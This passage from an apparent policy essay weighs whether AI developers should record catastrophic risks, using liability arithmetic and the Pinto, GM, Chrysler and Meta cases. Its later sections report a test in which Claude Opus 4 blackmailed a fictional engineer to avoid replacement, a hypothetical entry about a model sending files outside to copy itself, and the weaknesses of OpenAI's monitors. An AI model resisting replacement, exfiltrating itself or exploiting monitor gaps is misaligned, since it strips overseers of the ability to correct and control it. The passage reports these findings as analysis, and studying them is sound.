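| No entry, no action | 0.001 | 0.3 | $2 billion | $0.6 million |
| Entry, no action | 0.001 | 0.6 | $3 billion | $1.8 million |
| Entry and action | 0.0005 | 0.3 | $2 billion | $0.3 million |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the three before it. The average payment rises to $3 billion in the second row because half of the liability findings bring a punitive award equal to the compensation. An award of that size is realistic because the US Supreme Court suggested in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that when compensation is substantial, an equal punitive award may be about the most the Constitution allows.

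Recording a risk without acting on it is the worst choice for the company, because it triples the expected liability compared with recording nothing. Recording the risk and acting on it halves the liability, saving $0.3 million a year, but the company also has to pay for the precaution. If the precaution costs more than the saving, recording nothing is cheaper.

The precaution is worth much more to everyone else than to the company. It removes a 0.0005 annual chance of $2 billion in damage, which is worth $1 million a year. If it costs $600,000, society would be better off if the company took it, but the company would save $300,000 a year by leaving the risk out of the record.

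These results depend on the assumed probabilities. A company that can show a jury it investigated carefully might reduce its chance of being found liable from 0.3 to 0.1. Its expected liability after acting would then be $0.1 million, and it would be willing to spend up to $0.5 million on the precaution. Kierans and colleagues claim this benefit for good documentation, but it only narrows the gap.

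The example also assumes that nobody can act on a risk without recording it. One engineer could change a network setting without writing anything down, but a precaution that needs a budget and several teams would be hard to arrange without a written record.

### When the damages exceed what the company can pay

If the company has only $1 billion, it can lose no more than that, even though the harm is still $2 billion. Its expected cost is then $0.3 million if it stays silent, $0.6 million if it records the risk but doesn't act, and $0.15 million if it records the risk and acts. Recording and acting therefore saves the company only $0.15 million compared with silence, although the precaution is still worth $1 million to society.

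Punitive damages add nothing in this version, because compensation alone bankrupts the company. Writing an entry and then ignoring it adds only $0.3 million to the expected liability, down from $1.2 million in the earlier version. For the very largest catastrophes, then, fear of liability gives a company less reason to leave a risk out of its records than it first appears, but also less reason to prevent the catastrophe.

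In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell argues that liability in general is a weaker deterrent if victims may never sue or the company can't pay in full. He concludes that it is usually best to combine liability with regulation.

In Ramakrishnan's more detailed example, a developer worth $5 billion faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion in damage. It can reduce the risk to 1% for $10 million, 0.5% for $50 million, or 0.1% for $200 million. The $200 million option is best for society, because it costs $150 million more than the $50 million option but avoids another $800 million of expected damage.

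Under strict liability, the developer would choose the $10 million option. The $50 million option would cost $40 million more but reduce its own expected loss by only $25 million, which is 0.5% of $5 billion. A negligence rule can lead the developer to spend more on care, because it may escape liability altogether if it takes enough. If a court would excuse it for spending $50 million, it would do so rather than spend $10 million and still face an expected loss of $50 million.

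Even if the developer takes no precautions, its expected loss on Ramakrishnan's figures is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, so it would not spend $200 million to avoid being sued. The incentive from negligence is therefore too small to make it choose the $200 million option, although Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give it a significant incentive to do so.

He identifies a practical advantage of negligence liability. A company's general counsel can tell its leaders that good testing may save the company from bankruptcy, whereas under strict liability no amount of care offers that protection. But testing only protects the company if it can later prove what it did, so in this case its lawyers have a reason to want a record.

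### What company leaders have already said in public

Unlike the leaders of most companies, several leaders of AI companies have said publicly that their products might kill everyone, or something close to it. It is therefore unclear whether a jury would learn anything new from an internal entry about that risk.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco based on such statements. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's unfair competition law. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report, says they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They are not asking for damages. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* says the companies did not immediately respond to its request for comment.

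The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". It quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

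Statements like these make it hard for a developer to claim that a catastrophe was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues had already argued that courts are more likely to find serious misuse foreseeable when experts and companies acknowledge that it is possible. The suit may also help plaintiffs in later damages cases by collecting the quotations in one document.

If so, silence saves a company less than in the worked example. Suppose public warnings raise the chance of liability without an entry from 0.3 to 0.5. The expected cost of silence then rises from $0.6 million to $1 million, and silence is cheaper only if the precaution costs more than $0.7 million. A jury might also question why a company's risk register omits extinction when its chief executive discusses it in interviews.

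But the public warnings are too general to replace the entry. Altman's 2015 remark came years before ChatGPT, and Amodei's estimate covers every way AI could go badly. The hospital could not learn from either that a particular model had tried to send its files to an outside server, which manager was responsible, or that the company had agreed on no action. The hospital needs such details to prove that the company consciously disregarded this risk.

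The chief executive's interviews and the entry are more damaging together. The interviews show that the company's leaders took the risk of catastrophe seriously, and the entry shows that staff had seen a possible example of it. The company could dismiss the interviews as speculation or the entry as one engineer's worry, but it would find it awkward to do both. For frontier developers, an entry probably adds little to the case for foreseeability but a good deal to the case for punitive damages.

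### Whether a written warning makes a company careful

Stephen Casper, who co-wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same law. He argues that even one email can push a company to take a danger seriously, because a written warning makes the company more likely to be liable. He calls this the "6D effect", short for the duty to due diligence from discoverable documentation of dangers. On this view, employees who are worried about a risk should put it in writing.

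The worked example supports him, provided the entry already exists. The company can then no longer choose the $0.6 million row. If it ignores the entry, its expected cost is $1.8 million. Acting on the entry reduces that to $0.3 million, so the company would pay up to $1.5 million for the precaution. Without the entry, it would have paid at most $0.3 million. To protect itself in court, the company might even spend more than the $1 million that the precaution is worth to society.

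Managers can do this calculation too. If they have a say before the engineer writes anything, they will compare acting on the risk with staying silent about it, and may discourage the entry. The 6D effect therefore works best when engineers can write entries without asking permission, but a company pressured by this effect has a reason to require permission.

Bankruptcy also weakens the effect. If the company has only $1 billion, an existing entry makes it willing to pay $0.45 million for the precaution, less than half of what the precaution is worth.

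Casper's evidence consists of companies that ignored written warnings and later had to pay. These cases can't show how often a warning makes a company more careful, because a company that heeds one may prevent the accident and never appear in a court report. They also tend to involve dangers that someone knew how to fix. Nobody yet knows what precautions would be enough for the danger in the self-copying entry, and a nervous company might respond by commissioning a second memo that calls the test result inconclusive.

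Leaving a warning out of the record protects a company less than its managers may hope, because an engineer who warned a manager in person could still testify about it. If the company had trained its staff not to put such warnings in writing, it would have trouble arguing convincingly that the lack of a document shows the conversation never happened. But the engineer may have left the company by the time of the trial, or may remember the conversation differently from the manager, whereas a written entry would have kept its original date and wording.

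## What juries did with the safety documents of car makers and Meta

In the Ford Pinto case, the best-known American case about a company's safety documents, the jury heard evidence from reports that staff wrote at the time and from a former engineer's memory of conversations nine years earlier. Later juries read internal documents from General Motors (GM), Chrysler and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Much of the fear of written risk analysis comes from these cases, although the most notorious document among them never reached the jury.

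### Ford and the Pinto

Ford designed the Pinto in a hurry in the late 1960s, aiming for a car that weighed at most 2,000 pounds and cost at most $2,000. The styling left room for the fuel tank only behind the rear axle, where a crash could push it onto exposed bolt heads. In May 1972, Lilly Gray's Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto burst into flames. Gray died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns.

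In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages after a six-month trial. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, which Grimshaw had to accept to avoid a new trial. Both sides appealed, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award in 1981.

The document that people associate with the case is a 1973 memo by two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby. They wrote it for the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks. The memo compares the rule's benefits with its costs:

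| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cars and light trucks to modify | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

Gary Schwartz, a law professor, showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford did not use this memo to decide against fixing the Pinto, although many people think it did. The memo dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and it concerned American cars in general, according to a summary of his findings by the legal blog Overlawyered. The $200,000 figure came from NHTSA. Grimshaw's jury never saw the memo, which became famous because Mother Jones printed it the year before the verdict.

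Nine years after Schwartz published his correction, an academic who studies juries was still repeating the old account. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a law review article, MacCoun wrote that Ford had rejected an $11 change to each Pinto that could have prevented almost 200 deaths. A company that files a careful analysis with a regulator can't assume that later readers will know why it was written.

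The memo was also flawed in how it valued a life. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, explains that car makers of the period used roughly what a court would award the family, which is mostly lost earnings. Economists instead base the value on how much people accept for taking a small risk of death. If each of 10,000 workers receives $910 for a one-in-10,000 chance of death, the group receives $9.1 million for one expected death, the figure the US Department of Transportation was using when Viscusi wrote. Adjusted only for inflation, that is about $1.7 million in 1973 dollars. Using that value in the memo raises the benefits to about $320 million, more than twice the cost of the rule that Ford opposed.

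The jury did see documents about Ford's own cars. In Ford's crash tests, the fuel tanks of Pintos and prototypes failed at 21 miles per hour. A report for a management meeting in April 1971 recommended saving $20.9 million by waiting until 1976 to fit the tanks of all Ford cars with a protective "flak suit" or a rubber bladder, which would have cost $4 to $8 a car. According to another report, from September 1970, meeting the proposed crash standard would probably mean moving the tank, and there were no plans to do so.

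Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash-testing programme, linked these papers to senior managers. He testified that they knew the tank was vulnerable and went ahead to save money. He also described talking in the late 1960s to two engineers who had complained that management would not change the design if it cost anything. Ford objected when Copp told the jury that the company had forced him out for speaking up about safety, but the court allowed the testimony, partly because it was relevant to whether Ford had acted with malice. Fewer documents would have made Copp's account harder to confirm, but Ford could not have kept it from the jury.

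The appeal court did not criticise Ford for testing. It noted that engineers in the industry were expected to redesign a prototype that failed and test it again, and that Ford had sold the car unchanged. But it did object to the trade-off, writing that Ford balanced "human lives and limbs against corporate profits". Schwartz warns that the court's account of the facts needs careful reading, because an appeal court must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that won.

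In 1980, by contrast, an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after three teenagers burned to death in a Pinto. The judge had excluded most of Ford's internal documents because they concerned earlier model years. Their absence may not explain the acquittal, because prosecutors also had to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt and could rely only on Ford's failure to warn owners in the weeks before the crash.

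### The $2.40 memo and the 50-cent latch

In 1973, Edward Ivey, a GM engineer, estimated the cost per car of deaths in fuel-fed fires. He assumed that these fires killed at most 500 people a year in GM vehicles, valued each life at $200,000, and divided the total by the 41 million GM vehicles on the road, which came to about $2.40 a car. Ivey added that a human life was really beyond value, but people who quote him rarely include that sentence.

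Plaintiffs in fuel-fire cases obtained the memo and argued for years about why Ivey had written it. GM called it a junior engineer's work that had no influence on the company's designs. Plaintiffs said managers learned from it how much a safer fuel system was worth. The most expensive case in which the memo appeared was *Anderson v. General Motors*, tried in Los Angeles in 1999. A drunk driver had hit a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind on Christmas Eve 1993, and six people in the Malibu suffered burns. Their lawyers compared Ivey's $2.40 with the $8.59 that a safer design would have cost.

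The jury awarded $107 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. The judge reduced the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion, and the parties settled privately while GM was appealing. One juror said after the trial that people were just numbers to the company, which suggests that the calculation itself caused offence.

Ivey's figure was also easy to misuse. It is the yearly cost of deaths per car on the road, while the $8.59 for a safer tank is a single payment for a car that may last ten years. Over ten years, Ivey's figure comes to about $24 a car, so a tank that prevented a little more than a third of the deaths would have paid for itself. An engineer who did this calculation might have given GM an argument for the safer tank.

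*Jimenez v. Chrysler* concerned a six-year-old boy who died in 1994 when his family's minivan rolled over and the rear door opened. Chrysler had considered a stronger latch, which would have cost $100,000 for new tooling and 50 cents a vehicle. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, sees this verdict and the GM verdict as signs that juries punish companies for weighing cost against safety. He argues that jurors are unlikely to consider how rarely the latch would matter and instead compare its 50-cent cost with the child's death.

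That may be how they reasoned, but Chrysler's decision was hard to defend by Viscusi's own standard. The stronger latch would have cost $600,000 for a million minivans. The change was worth making if a life was valued at $9.1 million and the latch prevented at least one death per 15 million vehicles. Chrysler said the defect posed no significant risk, but the risk had to be nearly zero to justify keeping the weaker latch. In 2001 a federal appeals court threw out the punitive award for lack of evidence that Chrysler had been reckless.

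All three punitive awards shrank or disappeared. One fell from $125 million to $3.5 million, another from $4.8 billion to $1.1 billion, and the third from $250 million to nothing. A manager who remembers only the headline figures will overestimate what a document is likely to cost. But the lower figures may not be much comfort to a company facing a damaged reputation and years of appeals.

### The ignition switch and the words to avoid

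In the 2000s, some of GM's small cars had an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine while the car was moving, which also disabled the airbags. GM's engineers received reports of stalling from about 2004 but classed it as a customer convenience issue. They closed one inquiry in 2005 without a fix because none of the possible fixes had an acceptable business case. GM did not recall the cars until 2014.

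GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why. His report describes the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done but nobody did it, and the "GM salute", in which people folded their arms and pointed at others to show that the responsibility was someone else's. Some employees told him they took no notes at safety meetings because they thought GM's lawyers didn't want any, though none could name a lawyer who had said so.

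NHTSA provided more direct evidence. In May 2014 GM signed a consent order with the agency and paid $35 million, then the maximum fine, for failing to report the defect. The order included a 2008 GM training presentation that listed nearly 70 words and phrases staff should avoid in writing. The list contained lurid terms such as "deathtrap" and "rolling sarcophagus", but also ordinary engineering words such as "safety", "problem" and "defect". The presentation suggested writing "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". The list also included "catastrophic", so it would have discouraged a GM engineer from writing the severity field of the self-copying entry.

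Careful language didn't save GM much money. Brooke Melton died in one of the cars in 2010, and her parents sued the company. An engineer working for their lawyer compared old and new switches and found that someone had changed the part without changing its number. GM later paid about $600 million through a compensation fund for victims and their families, which accepted claims for 124 deaths. It also paid $900 million to settle a federal criminal case over concealing the defect.

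Viscusi notes that the Valukas report mentions no systematic study of the switch's safety, although all the major American car makers had produced systematic safety studies in the 1970s and 1980s. He argues that the earlier verdicts and the press had taught GM to stop producing them. The word list supports his argument, since it was evidently meant to keep certain sentences away from plaintiffs. But he calls the link only "likely", and he has no document in which GM gave the verdicts as its reason. Valukas also found a simpler failure. For years, the engineers handling the complaints did not understand that turning the switch off also turned off the airbags. Nobody has shown that they would have worked this out sooner if GM had won *Anderson*.

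### Viscusi's mock jurors

Real trials differ in too many ways to show how much a risk analysis adds to an award. For his 2000 study, Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service different versions of a car accident scenario. In some versions the company had not analysed the risk, and in others it had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the benefit, sometimes using the higher values of life that government agencies use.

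Jurors were more likely to award punitive damages against the companies that had analysed the risk, and the awards were larger. Even a sound analysis showing that the improvement was not worth its cost did not protect the company, though under Learned Hand's formula it should have been a defence to negligence. Jurors awarded still more against companies that had put a higher value on life. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand. If the company has written that a life is worth several million dollars, jurors have a figure in the millions to start from.

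This experiment is the best direct evidence that writing an analysis can itself cost a company money. According to MacCoun, the versions differed in the company's basis for declining to spend more on safety. The experiment therefore compares a company that declined without considering the risk with one that considered it and then declined. It can't show what happens to a company that analyses a risk and acts on it.

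MacCoun accepts Viscusi's finding but doubts part of his explanation. Viscusi attributes the finding to hindsight bias, but all his jurors knew about the accident, and he has no evidence that those who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely. They may instead have objected morally to trading lives for money. A company might correct a mistake about probability with better evidence, but showing jurors that its arithmetic was sound won't overcome a moral objection.

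MacCoun also warns that such experiments can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials. Viscusi's subjects decided alone, without the deliberation that may reduce such errors. Viscusi and four colleagues collected this research in a 2002 book on punitive damages, and Vidmar, a law professor at Duke, critiqued its claims. In 2008 the US Supreme Court declined to rely on the research because part of its funding came from Exxon, which was then contesting a punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill.

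Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that jurors made their worst errors in cases with a low probability and a large loss, and that state judges made fewer errors. This is bad for frontier developers, because the speculative risks they might record tend to be of that kind. But a further experiment in Viscusi's *Punitive Damages* found that the size of the award depended on how the company's economic analysis was presented at trial, so wording seems to matter even when the company's decision stays the same.

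### Meta in New Mexico and Los Angeles

Meta had hired social scientists to study its users, and their work included surveys of teenagers' experiences on Instagram. Frances Haugen, an employee, leaked some of the findings in 2021. Five years later, within weeks of each other, two juries saw Meta's internal research, emails and presentations.

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in 2023 under the state's Unfair Practices Act. The trial lasted nearly seven weeks, and on 24 March 2026 the jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unconscionable advantage of children's inexperience. According to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026), the jurors agreed that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation and about the company's effects on children's mental health. Meta's lawyers said the company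 discloses risks, works to remove harmful material and admits some gets through.

The jury imposed $375 million in penalties, the maximum of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations (ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*). The state had asked for $2 billion, and the jurors took only about seven hours to decide (Los Angeles Times' *As L.A. jury deliberates, another social media lawsuit ends in $375 million* (2026)).

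In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. said she had become hooked on Instagram and YouTube as a child and had suffered anxiety and depression as a result. Her lawyers focused on design features such as endless scrolling because federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post. On 25 March, after more than a week of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, including punitive damages. By ten votes to two, the jurors found that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and had failed to warn users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026).

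Both results have held up so far. On 9 June the Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to order a new trial because she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the woman regardless of the content she saw (CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*). In New Mexico, a second phase of the case, without a jury, addressed whether Meta had created a public nuisance. On 6 August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to address the harm, and to report twice a year for five years on its compliance with his order (KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026)). Meta said it would appeal against all of these decisions, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal in Los Angeles.

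The New Mexico total of $942 million is less than two days of Meta's revenue, which was $201 billion in 2025. The number of pending cases matters more. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* counts more than 3,300 in California's courts, against Meta and three other companies, and about 2,400 in federal court. At $6 million each, the California cases alone would total about $20 billion. But in the Harvard Gazette's *Social media firms lost two bellwether cases, but future remains unclear*, Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen said the plaintiffs had probably chosen a strong case to try early, so the average claim may be worth much less.

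### What the juries punished

The jurors could reach either verdict against Meta without faulting it for doing research. In New Mexico they had to decide whether Meta had misled people or taken unfair advantage of them. A statement is misleading only if the facts are different, and the research was evidence of the facts and helped to show that Meta knew them. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) reports that Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified at both trials, thought the findings seemed to contradict the way Meta portrayed itself in public.

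This kind of evidence matters in New Mexico because the state can collect a penalty for each violation only if the violation was wilful. According to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*, another jury in a later trial in the state decided that Meta had wilfully lied on 26 occasions about matters including data privacy and hate speech. The first case would have been much weaker if Meta had done the same research on teenagers but published its findings and said less about how safe its platforms were.

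The Los Angeles claims depended more on what the companies failed to do. A company that knows its design is dangerous can change the design or warn people, and the jury decided that Meta and YouTube had not given an adequate warning. Haugen reads both verdicts this way. She told NPR, in Michigan Public's *What's next for Meta in the wake of trial losses and layoffs?*, that Meta had explored several ways to build its products, weighed their advantages, and repeatedly chosen profit over safety.

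Her description would fit Ford in 1971 almost as well. Jurors who learn that a company compared two designs and took the more dangerous one may be angry about the choice or about the coldness of comparing them, and these explanations are hard to separate because both lead to the same verdict. Viscusi's experiment suggests that the comparison itself does some damage to the company's case. But in every one of these trials the company had also left the danger in place, and in the Pinto, Malibu and minivan cases the plaintiffs could say how much a fix would have cost. No jury in this group punished a company that studied a danger and then seriously tried to fix it, though such a company may never reach a jury.

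Doing no research would not have protected Meta from the New Mexico suit either. State investigators had opened accounts for fictional children and recorded the sexual solicitations the accounts received. NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026) reports that two of the main witnesses were Damon McCoy, an academic there, and Arturo Béjar, a former Meta executive, who had together written an outside study of Instagram's protections for teenagers. This evidence could show that children were in danger, while the internal documents were more useful for showing what Meta's managers knew and when.

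### Whether AI companies will study harm less

Within days of the verdicts, people warned that AI companies would learn the wrong lesson. Vanian noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had hired many researchers to study how AI affects its users and publish the results, and said the companies must now consider whether to keep paying for that work or suppress it. Eberly's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* summarises researchers' related worry that companies will concentrate on technical questions about their models and neglect the effects on people, especially children.

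Meta's own history partly supports the warning. According to Vanian, the company began to clamp down on its research teams after Haugen became a prominent whistleblower. That was years before either verdict, so publicity seems to have been enough to change its behaviour. By then, Meta's lawyers had also begun to take an interest in how researchers worded their findings. GM's word list is an older example of a company responding to legal danger by controlling what staff wrote.

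Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026), however, reported in the week of the verdicts that companies were paying new attention to children's safety, and quoted a prediction that they would reassess their platforms and make sure they understood them. The New Mexico judge's order also forces Meta to keep producing records about the safety of its platforms for five years.

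Neither side has measured the verdicts' effect on research. The warnings and the reassurances both date from the same few days in March 2026, before any AI company could have changed its research budget in response. A fall in published studies would be some evidence of cuts, though a company might continue the research and stop publishing it. Companies might also cut only some kinds of research. The verdicts concerned harm to users, so a general counsel worried about liability would look first at studies of chatbots and teenagers. Research on whether a model can copy itself is further from anything a jury has seen, although the investigations after the Hugging Face break-in have brought it closer.

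### Risks that have not happened yet

In the car makers' documents, Grush, Saunby and Ivey used accident statistics to multiply deaths by dollars, and any juror could understand and resent the result. Nobody can do that calculation for the self-copying entry, because the danger has no known probability. An entry that reads "not estimable" contains no dollar value for a human life and no number for jurors to use as an anchor. Viscusi's evidence suggests that it ought to be less inflammatory than Ivey's memo, even though the harm it describes is far worse.

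The advantage may not last once other people discuss the entry. An obvious precaution is to cut off the model's access to outside networks. Suppose a manager replies that this would delay a research project by three weeks and proposes reconsidering it next quarter. The file now contains a known precaution, an estimate of the delay it would cause and a decision to wait, much like the report that Ford's managers discussed in April 1971. If the model later escapes, the manager's reply will probably hurt the company more than the original entry will.

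Many speculative risks have no such precaution, so a plaintiff would have to argue that the developer should have stopped the work altogether. None of these juries considered a claim like that. No one has repeated Viscusi's experiment with a risk of unknown probability, or with a company that investigated a danger, found no remedy and wrote that down. Those experiments would be more useful to a safety team than any of the verdicts.

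The GM ignition switch case is the closest precedent for a company that leaves a danger out of its records, and GM paid far more for its silence than the $35 million fine. But people had died before anyone investigated, and the Meltons' engineer had a physical switch to examine. While a catastrophe is only possible, there is no wreckage to examine and no family has a reason to hire an expert. A company is likely to be penalized for an omission only after the harm occurs, and its managers may reasonably expect that this will never happen.

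The New Mexico verdict is different because the state's penalties were for misleading statements and unfair practices, and the state did not have to prove that a particular child had been injured. A state could use a similar law against an AI developer before any catastrophe if the developer's safety claims to customers conflicted with its own records. For example, the company might have told customers that its tests found no sign of models trying to escape, while the self-copying entry stayed open in its register. Such a law would be harder to apply to a model that nobody outside the company can buy.

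## What publicity and regulators do with a recorded risk

A recorded risk can cost a company money even if nobody sues. Reporters may turn it into an alarming story, and politicians may accuse the company of exaggerating. If the company has promised extra safeguards for dangerous models, it may have to pay for them once it records the risk. Leaving the risk out can now also create legal problems, because several laws require frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks and report what they find.

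### The blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card that described a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The company's emails implied that another model would soon replace Opus 4 and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the engineer went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new model shared its values.

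In May, Anthropic published the results of a test in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. The testers had designed the scenario to leave the model little choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement, but headlines tended to lead with the blackmail. The following month Anthropic ran a similar test on 16 models from several developers. Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%. Anthropic's rivals had therefore been selling models with much the same tendency, but the May stories were about Claude because Anthropic had run the test and published the result.

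Companies that publish less attract criticism too. Casper and colleagues say that Microsoft's silence about Bing Chat, whose threats users had discovered themselves, dismayed many AI researchers. Google DeepMind took weeks to publish a safety report on its flagship model in 2025, and its first attempt was thin, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. But a missing report mainly interests specialists, while anyone can follow a story about an AI that resorts to blackmail. Judging from these few cases, a developer that tests and reports draws more public attention than one that does neither, unless users find the problem first.

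Anthropic also faced a complaint about a broken promise when it launched Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, as a precaution. Obsolete pointed out that in 2023 the company had committed to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. The old promise became newsworthy only because Anthropic had acknowledged the risk. The reporter could not have made the same comparison for a developer with no published policy.

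### Scaremongering, customers and staff

In October 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening people to get rules that would burden smaller rivals. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's leaders, about why people should be somewhat afraid of AI.

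Similar complaints predate this quarrel. Casper and colleagues quote a 2024 letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected to a California AI bill's "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". They also quote two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think estimating the probability of such risks is meaningless because there are no past data. A safety team that writes "not estimable" would agree with them that the probability can't be estimated, but would disagree about whether to act on the risk.

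The suspicion of self-interest is reasonable when a company issues a public warning, because the warning can make its product sound powerful and its managers responsible. The suspicion makes much less sense for an entry in a private register, since an engineer writing for a dozen colleagues isn't trying to impress Congress. If the entry leaked, though, some readers would say the company had hidden a danger, and others would say it had made one up.

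Customers who left because of any of this are hard to find. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks that the company's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, a period that included the blackmail headlines. By June 2026 investors had valued the company at $965 billion, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*. The company might have grown faster without the bad press, but such a loss would be almost impossible to detect.

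Customers do object to precautions. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) acknowledges that many users find the safeguards on its Fable 5 model too broad. The company also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and says that this policy has "real costs for us with customers". There is evidence that acting on a recorded risk loses a developer some goodwill, but much less evidence that publishing the risk does.

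In March 2026 the Pentagon, a very large customer of Anthropic, declared the company a supply-chain risk, which could limit federal agencies' use of its models. The Indian Express traces this to a dispute over military use, in which Anthropic insisted on safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Because the dispute was about what customers may do with the model, a shorter risk record would not have prevented it.

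The evidence about staff is indirect, but it doesn't suggest that talk of catastrophic risk drives engineers away. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Pay and growth may explain much of the difference.

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

A safety framework makes it easier to predict what a company will have to do if it records a risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has two main levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". Once OpenAI puts a model at one of these levels, it is committed to applying that level's safeguards.

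In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, became the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines High as the ability to remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

The evidence for a High rating was mixed. OpenAI used three tests, in which the model solved hacking puzzles, exploited flaws in web applications and attacked simulated networks. The model passed OpenAI's threshold on all three and completed 80% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. But OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks had no active defenders. Irregular, an outside security firm, also tested the model on a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and the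 model solved none of them. OpenAI still chose the High rating, saying it could not rule out that the model warranted it.

"Cannot rule out" is a useful test for a speculative risk because a company can apply it without knowing the probability, but acting on the result can take a lot of work and limit what the company offers. The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex took several teams months of work, and outside testers spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat one part of them. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that OpenAI was holding back full access through its programming interface, which would let customers automate the model at scale. Some paying users also got a weaker product. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, explains that monitors send suspicious requests to an older model, GPT-5.2, although the company expected this to affect very little traffic.

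These monitors make many mistakes. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 24.1% of the model responses that the main monitor flagged were harmful or high-risk. OpenAI accepted this many false alarms because it wanted the monitor to miss as few dangerous responses as possible, but the monitor still missed about 11% of them. An engineer who proposes a High rating is in effect proposing to burden colleagues with all of this for a danger that may not exist.

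The same system card describes a risk similar to the one in the self-copying entry. OpenAI writes that a model that was good at hacking, could work alone for long periods and was inclined to copy itself out of the company "could plausibly succeed". OpenAI had been monitoring its internally deployed models for five months, but the monitors checked the models' work only afterwards and so could not prevent harm. OpenAI admitted that this would not be an adequate safeguard against such risks.

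The company did not apply its precautionary rule to self-copying. It had adopted safeguards against hacking because it could not rule the danger out. For self-copying, it wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" that the model had the inclination or the necessary ability to work alone, and that it had no robust test of that ability and was relying on substitutes. Both positions may be defensible, but they put the burden of proof on opposite sides, so when nobody can measure a danger, the choice between them can decide whether safeguards are required.

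### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

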